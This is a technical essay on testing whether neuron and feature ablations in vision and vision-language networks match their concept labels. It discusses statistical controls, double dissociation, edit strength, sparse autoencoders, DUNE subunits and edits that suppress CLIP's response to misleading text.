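A network that can no longer recognise any beagles scores better than one that gets one more photograph wrong in every class. To expose such failures, experimenters should report the largest off-label drop next to the score and name the class. They should also report the largest off-label gain, because a 14-point gain in one class cancels a 14-point loss in another.

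Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, change one feature inside CLIP and measure how the probabilities of thousands of words change. If the edit moves all the probability to $n$ words in equal parts, the score is $1/n$, so an edit that promotes only "dragon" scores 1. They point out that a feature can score well while promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally. The score counts the affected words without checking whether they belong together or match a label. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) tests language models with a measure closer to the score above, giving higher scores to edits that disrupt a target concept and spare the others.

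### How large a drop chance can produce

An ablation shifts many logits slightly, so in nearly every class a few photographs change from correct to incorrect or back. Suppose $b$ of a class's $n$ photographs become incorrect and $c$ become correct. The class accuracy drop is $100(b-c)/n$ points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the drop would be

$$\frac{100\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

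Zhou and colleagues used the scene collection Places, with 200 photographs per class. If chance makes an average of five correct classifications per class wrong and five wrong ones correct, the change in a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{10}/200$, or about 1.6 percentage points. The largest drop among 365 classes is typically about three standard deviations, so the worst-hit class will show a drop of nearly 5 points even if the edit affects all classes equally.

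With ImageNet's 50 photographs per class and the same rate of changes, the worst of its 1,000 classes would lose 10 to 12 points by chance. The beagles lost 14 points, which is barely more than that. Youth hostels lost 23 points without the "bed" unit, far more than chance would produce on Places. Stronger edits change more photographs and so produce more noise. With 20 changes in each direction, the worst Places class would lose about 9 points by chance.

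The network classifies the same photographs before and after the edit, so a paired test is appropriate. McNemar's test leaves out the photographs whose results didn't change and checks whether the rest changed mostly in one direction. A Places class that loses ten correct classifications and gains one drops 4.5 points in accuracy, as does a class that loses 35 and gains 26. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1% for the first class and 31% for the second, so only the first gives much reason to suspect real damage.

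Testing all 365 Places classes requires a stricter threshold for each class, $0.05/365$ or about 0.00014, to keep the risk of even one false alarm at 5%. A class that gains no photographs would need to lose 14, or 7 points, to meet that threshold. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would need to lose 16 of its 50 photographs, or 32 points. ImageNet's validation set is therefore too small to confirm moderate damage to a class that nobody singled out beforehand.

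Writing down the predicted classes also helps here because the experimenter can test them together. The three vehicle classes lost 18 of 150 photographs. If none changed the other way, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is about 1 in 130,000. The same calculation gives 1.6% for the beagles' loss of seven photographs, which is weak evidence because beagles were the worst of 997 classes.

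The experimenter should therefore test the beagles again on photographs that were not used to single them out. With only one class to test, six losses and no gains would be enough for statistical significance. If the drop of 14 points is real, 200 new beagle photographs should show about 28 losses. A held-out set also gives a fairer estimate of the damage, since the largest measured drop in any class is probably due in part to chance.

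### Photographs without the concept

One test is to edit a neuron and check whether the model's output changes on images without the labeled concept. If editing a "wheel" neuron changes the output for a photograph without wheels, that effect is off-label. The test is also useful within the classes that the label predicts the edit will affect. If ablating a "bed" neuron reduces accuracy as much on bedroom photographs with no bed in view as on those with one, the neuron probably contributes something besides beds, perhaps information about lamps or wallpaper. It could also contribute a constant that later layers depend on, so the test can show that the label is incomplete without showing what is missing.

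Finding photographs that really lack the concept can be difficult. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied an attention head in CLIP that attends to written words. They compared its attention on ImageNet photographs with and without added text. On the photographs without added text, the attention values formed two groups, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in the group with higher values. Anyone who treated these photographs as free of text would have mistaken an on-label effect for an off-label one.

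### Random units and random directions

Ablating any unit removes some signal, so the damage means little without a comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared units with random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one of the resulting coordinates to zero, and reversed the rotation. For a list of activations $a$, this gives

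$$a' = a - (r \cdot a)\,r$$

where $r$ is the direction that belongs to the zeroed coordinate. Take two units with activations $(10, 0)$ and the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then $r \cdot a$ is 6, and the new activations are $(6.4, -4.8)$. Ablating the first unit would have given $(0, 0)$.

Random directions are a fair match for units in the amount they remove. A rotation preserves the sum of squares,

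$$\sum_j (r_j \cdot a)^2 = \sum_u a_u^2$$

so zeroing each direction in turn removes, on average, as much squared activation as zeroing each unit in turn.

In both AlexNet and ResNet18, ablating units did more damage to the worst-hit class than ablating random directions. Overall accuracy differed so little that Zhou and colleagues magnified the scale a thousandfold to make the gap visible. The comparison may understate how much units matter. If the edit comes after the ReLU, ablating a random direction can produce negative activations, such as the −4.8 above, which later layers never normally receive and which could add to the damage.

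The rotation shows that single units carry concentrated information about particular classes, but it doesn't test their labels, because it counts damage to the worst-hit class whether or not the label predicts that class. To test the label "wheel", an experimenter can compare how much the vehicle classes suffer when the wheel unit is ablated and when units with other labels are ablated. These control units should be about as active as the wheel unit, because Hayne and colleagues found that damage depended on a combination of selectivity and activity. A wheel unit compared with nearly silent units would look important simply because it is active.

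*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* describes such controls for an audio-language model that judges whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. For each group of neurons tested, the 2026 study draws 20 random groups that match it in the number of neurons per layer. For the eight groups with the largest effects, it adds 20 more that also match how often and how strongly the neurons fire. The chance that a tested group does more damage than all 20 controls by luck is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Testing many units would require more controls.

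A control can also show that a label that seems successful does not predict an edit's effect. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examines neurons that respond to speckle, or grainy image noise, in a network that reconstructs images. The experimenters restored only the 36 neurons most relevant to speckle and compared the result with six control sets. Although these neurons' activity tracked the noise, restoring them did not improve the reconstruction.

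Even when an edit works, part of its effect may come from general disruption. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test that blurs the part of a photograph that a feature responds to. In the version with larger regions, this lowered the logit of the correct class by 4.50 on average, while blurring a random region elsewhere lowered it by 1.07. About a quarter of the 4.50 drop could therefore come from blurring any part of the photograph.

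Experimenters who record only a unit's own activation, as Gupta and Kumar did in their patch swaps, cannot detect harm to the network's accuracy on particular classes, even with good controls.

### Double dissociation

Suppose ablating a unit labeled "bed" makes a network worse at recognizing bedrooms but not waterfalls. The unit may matter specifically for bedrooms, or bedrooms may be easy to disrupt because "hotel room" always scores almost as high. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A. A difference in how easily the tasks are disrupted can't explain both results.

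Zhou and colleagues report how much removing the bed unit damages bedrooms and how much removing a waterfall unit damages waterfalls. The test also requires the effect of removing the bed unit on waterfalls and of removing the waterfall unit on bedrooms, which they don't state.

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale, to 25 cultural groups and three kinds of model. Removing the neurons linked to one culture lowered performance on questions about that culture but largely preserved it on questions about the others. Removing random neurons changed little. Fragility is unlikely to explain these results, because a different culture's questions would have to be the fragile ones each time.

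The emotion experiment in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* silenced 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness, which is half of such a test. The other half would be to silence neurons specific to another emotion and find that the model still recognizes anger and happiness.

A double dissociation proves very little when there are only two classes, because every answer that an edit takes from one class goes to the other. Any edit that shifts the balance therefore harms one class and appears to spare or help the other. In the audio study, removing neurons that favour "healthy" makes "impaired" more likely, and removing neurons that favour "impaired" does the reverse. Neurons that responded only to loudness could produce the same pattern if loudness happened to shift the balance. The researchers therefore tested for specificity by comparing the class-favouring neurons with random and activity-matched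 neurons. Tests on networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant need the same controls.

### Changing the edit and its strength

If zeroing, mean replacement and resampling all cause the damage, it is less likely to depend on a badly chosen neutral value. Amplifying the neurons provides another check. *OrthoEraser* (2026) reports that suppressing selected neurons in an image generator reduced the number of pictures flagged for sensitive content to five, while suppressing a random set of the same size had no comparable effect. Amplifying the selected neurons made sensitive content more likely. General damage to the pictures wouldn't explain that increase, though it could have explained the reduction from suppression.

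Testing an edit at several strengths is better than testing it at one, because a weak edit looks specific when it has little effect on any class. To compare two edits, an experimenter should adjust their strengths until both do the same on-label damage, then compare the off-label damage.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, measured this trade-off in a model that writes captions for photographs. To remove a concept such as "cake", they found the components that most supported the answer "yes" to the question whether the picture showed a cake. They then replaced each component's activation with

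$$a_{\text{new}} = -s\,a_{\max}$$

and varied $s$. For each strength, they recorded how often the caption no longer mentioned the target and how many of the other concepts in the original caption survived. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure, since it measures both what the edit should change and what it should preserve. But the share of surviving concepts is still an average. If removing "cake" always removed "candle" too, the average over all the other concepts might hardly show it.

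Very strong edits can also cause damage that has little to do with a unit's normal role. When Joseph and colleagues turned features in CLIP up to their maximum effect, some promoted one concept or a few related ones, some had almost no effect, and others changed the probabilities of hundreds or even thousands of concepts. These widespread changes look like severe off-label damage. Joseph and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the edit may have pushed the activations too far outside their usual range. That explanation would be more likely if the widespread changes disappeared at moderate strengths while the intended effect remained.

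### Removing the units that MILAN labelled as text

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose units by their activity or by the damage their removal caused. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports an experiment that selected them by their MILAN labels. The researchers trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 photographs per class, and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the photographs. The test set had 100 other photographs per class, each with a random class name that was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% without misleading text, so it had learned to rely partly on the writing.

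MILAN's developers examined 1,024 units, and MILAN's descriptions of 300 of them contained "text", "word" or "letter". The developers zeroed each of these 300 units on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on validation photographs, which resembled the training set. They then zeroed the units cumulatively, starting with the one whose removal had reduced accuracy least. Zeroing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 points, or 49 of the 1,000 photographs. This recovered 44% of the accuracy lost because of the misleading text.

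They also ranked all the units the same way and removed them regardless of label. This raised accuracy by less than 1 point, so the larger gain didn't come simply from deleting units the network didn't need. This is good evidence that the labels helped find units responsible for the errors.

The 4.9-point gain is probably too high, though. The developers used the misleading test photographs to decide how many units to remove, and reported accuracy on those photographs. When they used the validation photographs to decide instead, they removed eight units and gained 3.1 points. This is a better estimate of the gain someone could expect without knowing the test set.

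The published results give only average accuracies, so they don't show whether every class benefited. If nine classes had gained 7.7 points each and the tenth had lost 20, the average gain would still have been 4.9 points. Checking each class would have been easy, since there were only ten.

They also leave out accuracy after the edit on photographs without text, the most direct check for off-label damage. The 69.9% was measured before the edit. Validation accuracy began a lasting decline after eight units, which has two possible explanations. About half of the validation photographs carried the correct class name, and the label predicts that a network that reads less well should do worse on those. The other half had no text, so a fall there would mean that the units also did something else. The developers could have distinguished between these explanations by reporting accuracy for each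 half.

The researchers stopped after removing 13 text units and left 287 in place, which also needs explaining. If the label "text" described everything these units did, removing more of them should have kept helping, because the written name in a test photograph was right only about one time in ten and the network had little to gain from reading it. Many of the remaining units may have carried other information as well. But the researchers left the units that mattered most on the validation photographs until last, and removing hundreds of units might damage the network whatever their labels. Removing 287 units with other labels but similar activations and similar individual importance would help to distinguish these explanations.

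The control that ignored labels wasn't matched in this way. A ranking of all 1,024 units may start with units that are barely active, and removing those would hardly change the answer to any photograph. The 13 text units may have had more effect partly because they were more active. The experiment also only zeroed units, and it didn't show that removing units with another label harms something else while leaving the influence of the text unchanged.

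### More recent edits against misleading text

In later work on the same problem, Hufe and colleagues measured side effects more thoroughly. They studied CLIP, which can label a photograph of a cat as a goose if someone writes "goose" on it. They pasted words into photographs and ranked CLIP's attention heads by how much of their attention fell on the words. They then switched off the heads in that order, leaving a head on only if switching it off didn't help against misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs fell by a full point. The edit blocks only what the switched-off heads send to the class token, the position CLIP uses for its final answer.

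Across five sizes of CLIP, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with misleading text by 16.7 to 22.1 points. On ordinary photographs from three datasets, nearly all the changes were smaller than 1 point. The two exceptions came from the same model, which lost 1.17 points on dishes (Food-101) and 1.74 on aircraft. That model lost only 0.24 points on ImageNet-100, the only one of the three datasets that the experimenters had used to choose the heads. Measurements of side effects are therefore more convincing when they come from data that the experimenters didn't use to limit those effects.

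Hufe and colleagues also repeated the test with a graded edit. They varied the share of each head's attention that stayed on the class token from none to all in steps of a tenth, with the rest going to the image, instead of switching the heads off. The less attention went to the image, the less the written words influenced the answer, so the improvement probably didn't depend on the choice of zero in the original edit.

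The figures for ordinary photographs are averages over whole datasets. If the 101 classes of Food-101 are equally large, a loss of 1.17 points could mean that accuracy fell by about a point on every dish, or by 59 points on each of two dishes and not at all on the rest. The loss on aircraft may not be off-label, because aircraft often carry the name of an airline, and a model that ignores writing can't use that name to identify them. Comparing aircraft photographs with and without visible lettering would test this.

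Off-label effects can also be improvements. On a version of CLIP for skin lesions, the edit improved accuracy on three of four datasets even without misleading text. The description "reads text" doesn't predict this improvement, unless the photographs already contained some writing.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, report larger gains of up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP, with a loss of up to 1% on ordinary photographs. They point out that an edit of this kind changes the selected heads on every photograph, including those without text. Their solution is to suppress a head only when it is unusually active. If $\varphi_i(x)$ is the size of what head $i$ contributes to the class token for photograph $x$, they suppress it when

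$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\varphi_i$ on photographs without text, and $\theta$ is a threshold.

With this condition, suppressing the heads barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. The improvement is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the heads only process text. The condition does not suppress the heads on most photographs without text, so accuracy there can hardly fall, whatever else the heads do. A stricter test would use photographs without text that still push a head above the threshold, and check whether suppressing that head changes the answer.

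## Whether splitting units into cleaner features makes edits match their labels

Suppressing a component only when it is unusually active leaves most photographs unaffected, but the component still responds to the same things. A more ambitious approach replaces each unit with several features that each respond to one concept, which researchers then label and edit instead. If a unit responds to both peacocks and vans, removing its "van" feature should leave the response to peacocks unchanged.

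Three papers from 2023 and 2024 introduced the main ways of applying this idea to vision networks. None edited a network to check whether the new features matched their labels better than units do. Later studies did edit features and found that the edits were more specific but still had several of the old problems.

### Sorting a unit's top images

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, started with the 100 images that most activated a unit in a late layer of the classifier Inception V3. They described each image by the average activation of each of the layer's 2,048 units, so images counted as similar if they activated the whole layer in similar ways. A clustering algorithm then merged similar images into groups until the groups were further apart than a set distance. After dropping outliers and groups of fewer than five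 images, they averaged the activations within each group and scaled the result to length 1. They call the resulting direction for each group a concept vector.

One unit's top images separated into peacocks and vans, and another's into apples and sports scenes. The second unit also had three images of net-like patterns, but the method discarded this group because it was too small. The number of concepts depends on the chosen distance. For example, a unit for underwater images gave separate directions for general underwater scenes and scuba divers at one distance, but a single direction at a higher distance.

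Eight people tried to pick out an image that belonged to a different concept vector, and all of them succeeded every time. The groups therefore look coherent, but a coherent group doesn't guarantee a specific edit. Suppose the peacock-and-van unit fires at 10 on both, a feather unit fires at 10 on peacocks only, and a wheel unit fires at 10 on vans only. In that order, the activations are $(10, 10, 0)$ for a peacock and $(10, 0, 10)$ for a van, and the peacock direction is about $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$. Removing that direction from the van photograph gives

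$$(10, 0, 10) - 7.07 \times (0.71, 0.71, 0) \approx (5, -5, 10)$$

For the van, the edit halves the shared unit's activation and leaves the feather unit at −5, which is impossible after a ReLU. Zeroing the shared unit would have removed all 10, so editing along the direction does less damage there, but it still affects vans. Some overlap is unavoidable with this method because the shared unit is active in both groups and contributes to both averages.

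Other ways of finding concept directions can mix concepts too. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) studied directions trained to separate images of a concept from other images. The directions for mutually exclusive concepts tended to point away from each other, so the "red" direction also meant "not green" and "not blue". Adding "red" along that direction also removes some green.

### Tracing what drives the unit

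Another weakness of grouping images by the whole layer's activations is that these activations reflect everything in the photograph. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit for vegetation on the horizon. Two of its top images can produce very different layer activations because one contains an airplane and the other a boat, although neither object is relevant to the unit.

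They therefore grouped images by what drove the unit. For each of a unit's 100 top images, they estimated how much every unit $i$ in the previous layer contributed to unit $u$:

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_u}{\partial a_i}$$

If lipstick and wild boars excite the unit through different earlier units, the lists of contributions for their photographs should form separate clusters. The method sorts the lists into a fixed number of clusters, usually two, and treats each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. It assigns a new photograph to the virtual neuron whose typical contributions are closest to the photograph's own.

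In three ResNets, the resulting groups of image crops were more distinct, as measured by CLIP, than groups based on the layer's activations. This supports the idea that different concepts reach a polysemantic unit by different routes. But the score measures how similar the crops look, and Dreyer and colleagues left correcting models to future work. An experimenter could zero the lipstick-and-boar unit only on photographs assigned to "boar". That would leave most lipstick photographs unaffected but fail on a photograph with both, since each photograph is assigned to only one virtual neuron.

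### Rewriting a whole layer

Sparse autoencoders don't start from any particular unit. They are small networks that learn to rewrite all the activations $x$ of a layer as a sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error in this sum and the total activity of the features, so only a few features should be active for each input. There are usually more features than units, so concepts in superposition may each get their own feature. To ablate a feature, an experimenter subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the layer's activations.

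*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to five early layers of InceptionV1. One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on activity, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the third was partly a product of the training settings. Gorton also found detectors for curve orientations that no single unit covered. For the analysis, Gorton inspected images from ten levels of activation instead of only the highest. The paper presents selected examples and does not edit any features.

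The features are only relatively sparse. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained autoencoders with 6,144 features on a middle layer of the vision transformer DINOv2 and found an average of 552 active at each image position.

The sum is also only approximate. Bağcı and colleagues replaced the activations in DINOv2's last layer with the output of several kinds of sparse autoencoder. The network's ImageNet accuracy, normally 84.3%, ranged from 77.6% to almost 84.3% with the autoencoders, but the most accurate autoencoder had features that were harder to describe with one concept than the original neurons. Passing activations through an autoencoder can therefore lower accuracy before anyone changes a feature. Li avoids this by subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution.

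### Splitting a unit without changing the network

DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, combines the exactness of the original network with features that researchers can edit directly. Like *PURE*, it groups a unit's strong activations by the earlier units that caused them, but it then builds the groups into the network:

1. Collect the image positions that activate the unit most strongly, up to 400,000 of them.
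2. For each position, multiply every incoming activation by its weight, which gives that input's exact contribution to the unit before any ReLU.
3. Cluster the lists of contributions. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters, and units with only one cluster stay as they are.
4. Create one subunit per cluster. An input that contributes clearly more to one cluster gives its whole weight to that subunit. If several clusters share the lead, their subunits divide the weight, and if there is no clear lead, all subunits get equal parts.
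5. Add the subunits together to recover the original unit's value.

As an invented example, suppose the peacock-and-van unit receives weights of 2 from a feather unit, 3 from a windscreen unit and 1 from a blue unit. Splitting it gives the feather weight to the peacock subunit, the windscreen weight to the van subunit, and half of the blue weight to each. A peacock photograph activates the feather unit at 4 and the blue unit at 2, and a van photograph activates the windscreen unit at 3 and the blue unit at 2.

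| Photograph | Original unit | Peacock subunit | Van subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacock | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Van | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Zeroing the van subunit lowers the unit's value from 11 to 1 on the van but only from 10 to 9 on the peacock. Without an edit, the subunits always add up to the original value, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. An earlier method could also split convolutional channels exactly, but Bağcı and colleagues note that it needed labelled concepts.

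The subunits fit single concepts better than the neurons they came from. In DINOv2, a subunit's activation had an average correlation of 0.34 with its best single concept, compared with 0.10 for the original neurons and 0.33 for the best sparse autoencoder. These correlations were measured on images not used to choose the concept, and they cover the full range of activations rather than only the top images. A correlation of 0.34 still leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained. Creating more subunits would not have been enough by itself, because when Bağcı and colleagues split the weights at random, the top images of the resulting subunits were no more alike than those of the original neurons.

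### Taking the cake out of the caption

To test edits, Bağcı and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures, on photographs from the COCO collection. For each of 37 kinds of object, such as "cake", they chose 80 photographs that showed the object and whose original caption from the model mentioned it. They excluded five cases in which the judge did not find the object in the original caption, leaving 2,955.

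For each photograph, they suppressed the subunits that most supported answering "yes" when asked whether the object was there, using enough subunits to cover 20% to 100% of the total support. They did the same with the original neurons and with the features of four kinds of sparse autoencoder.

A vision-language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether the new caption still mentioned the target object or a close synonym. For the other objects in the original caption, a program checked whether the same words still appeared. Both measurements are necessary because an edit that makes the model write nonsense also removes the target. The strongest edit to the original neurons removed the target from 98% of captions but kept only 2% of the other objects.

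The table shows the setting at which each method had the highest product of the two rates.

| Components edited | Target removed | Other objects kept | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 45.0% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 47.7% | 59.9% | 28.6% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 47.5% | 64.0% | 30.4% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9% |
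| DUNE subunits | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9% |

At this setting DUNE removed the most targets but kept fewer of the other objects than three of the autoencoders did. A milder DUNE edit gives a fairer comparison because it removed targets at nearly the same rate as edits to the original neurons and the best autoencoder. It removed 54.1% of targets and kept 67.0% of the other objects, so a third of the other objects still disappeared. The neuron edit kept about 26 percentage points fewer of the other objects, and the autoencoder edit kept 7 points fewer.

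Some of the autoencoders' losses came from reconstruction. With the Archetypal autoencoder in place and no feature suppressed, 79.8% of the other objects stayed in the caption, compared with 97.1% for DUNE. Rewording could also count as a loss for any method, since a caption that replaced "car" with "vehicle" would fail the word check, although the judge would have accepted a synonym for the target.

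The benchmark doesn't count objects that an edit adds. In one published example, suppressing the subunits that supported "dog" made the model describe a bird in the dog's place. The bird is a clear off-label effect, but it doesn't lower the score if the rest of the caption stays the same. In another example, suppressing "car" also removed the windscreen and the road junction from the description. Losing the windscreen is expected because it is part of the car, but losing the junction is harder to justify.

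The most important limitation for judging labels is that the experimenters chose the subunits without using concept labels. They picked a new set for each photograph, based on each subunit's estimated effect on the answer. The best DUNE setting zeroed every subunit with a positive contribution, which may be a large part of the layer because DUNE's subunits are rarely at exactly zero. The results show that finer components allow more specific edits, but not that a person who reads the label "cake" on one subunit can predict the effect of removing it.

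### Problems that remain after the split

A feature that responds to one concept can still affect several classes. If an autoencoder feature is in the last layer before the class scores, ablating it changes the logit of class $k$ by

$$\Delta z_k = -f_i(x)\sum_u w_{ku}\,d_{iu}$$

where $d_{iu}$ is unit $u$'s part in the feature's direction. The sum acts as the feature's outgoing weight, and it can be positive for whippets and negative for pugs even if only dog snouts activate the feature.

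DUNE gives each subunit the same outgoing weights as the original unit. If the peacock-and-van unit supports both "minivan" and "peacock", as the cat-and-car unit did with its two classes, zeroing the van subunit reduces support for both. Editing a subunit affects fewer photographs than editing the whole unit, but on those photographs it still affects the same classes in the same proportions.

Redundancy also remains after splitting. DUNE splits each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons can carry the same concept, as Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge. In the caption experiment, zeroing every autoencoder feature that supported the target removed it from only 10% to 12% of captions, including the 2% to 9% that lost it without any suppression. The rest of the layer may have carried enough information for the captions to mention the object, or the estimates of each feature's contribution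 may have missed important features.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar result in an aircraft classifier. It selected eight features labeled as parts such as landing gear, cockpits and fuselage windows. Suppressing them did not flip any predictions, even though the experiment used the 50 image patches that activated each feature most. The evidence for an aircraft's type seems to be spread over several features and image regions. Some of the features also responded to more than one thing. The one for rear landing gear was also active around engines, and all its top patches showed Boeing 737s, so the label "landing gear" omits engines and covers too many aircraft.

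The autoencoders gave their best results in the caption experiment only with edits stronger than zeroing, which set the selected features to negative values. The features' own activations are never negative, so the later layers received combinations that no photograph produces. Some objects may have disappeared from the captions because of this unfamiliar input rather than because of anything the features normally do.

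Training a sparse autoencoder again on the same network can give different features, a difficulty that units don't have. Li paired each feature with the most similar one from a second training run, removed each separately, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. The test is lenient, since a matched feature with only half the effect would just pass. Even so, the share of pairs that passed ranged from 12% to 70% across three settings in the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Many features do recur, since no pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

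Similar directions aren't enough to make two edits equivalent, because the features may be active on different parts of the image. Li measures how far two features differ in what they add to the layer with

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the similarity of their directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of their activity across image positions, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have identical directions and equal strength but $\rho$ is 0.8, the result is 0.4, well above the limit of 0.25. A researcher might give both the same label, yet removing them would make different changes to the layer. Li also wanted to know whether features that passed kept their names in the second run, but the available object annotations named too few of them to tell.

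Labels on the split features have the same problem as labels on whole units. People wrote the short labels on DUNE's published examples after looking at the images that most activated each subunit. Such images can't show which concepts suppress a subunit or what later layers do with its output.

### More specific than a unit

Defenders of splitting units can reply that a feature doesn't have to be perfect, only more specific than the unit it replaces. The caption experiment supports this. Editing DUNE's subunits to remove an object from a model's descriptions will do less harm than editing neurons.

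Features also give an experimenter more concepts to choose from. In a late layer of CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found that 10% to 15% of both neurons and features could be steered, meaning that changing one clearly shifted the output towards particular words. In a sample of a quarter of each, features could promote about 550 of 5,000 words and neurons only about 50. Features covered more words partly because there were so many more of them, about 12,000 in the sample compared with some 190 neurons. Neurons covered more words per unit, with one word for every four neurons compared with one for every 22 features. But a person who wants to edit a particular concept, such as "dragon", only needs one component that promotes it, and is much more likely to find one among the features.

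Joseph and colleagues also found practical uses for these edits. For instance, suppressing features for blond hair made CLIP better at classifying gender in photographs of celebrities, where blond hair and gender are correlated. An edit like this can match its label even if some other features in the layer don't have reliable labels.

The reply is convincing when experimenters measure what else an edit changes, which they don't always do. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) suppresses the features of the correct ImageNet label, boosts those of a randomly chosen label, and scores the edit by how close the model's answer comes to the new label. Boosting more features, or boosting them more strongly, raises this score. But the score doesn't measure whether the model still describes the rest of the picture correctly, so it can't establish that the features are more specific than neurons.
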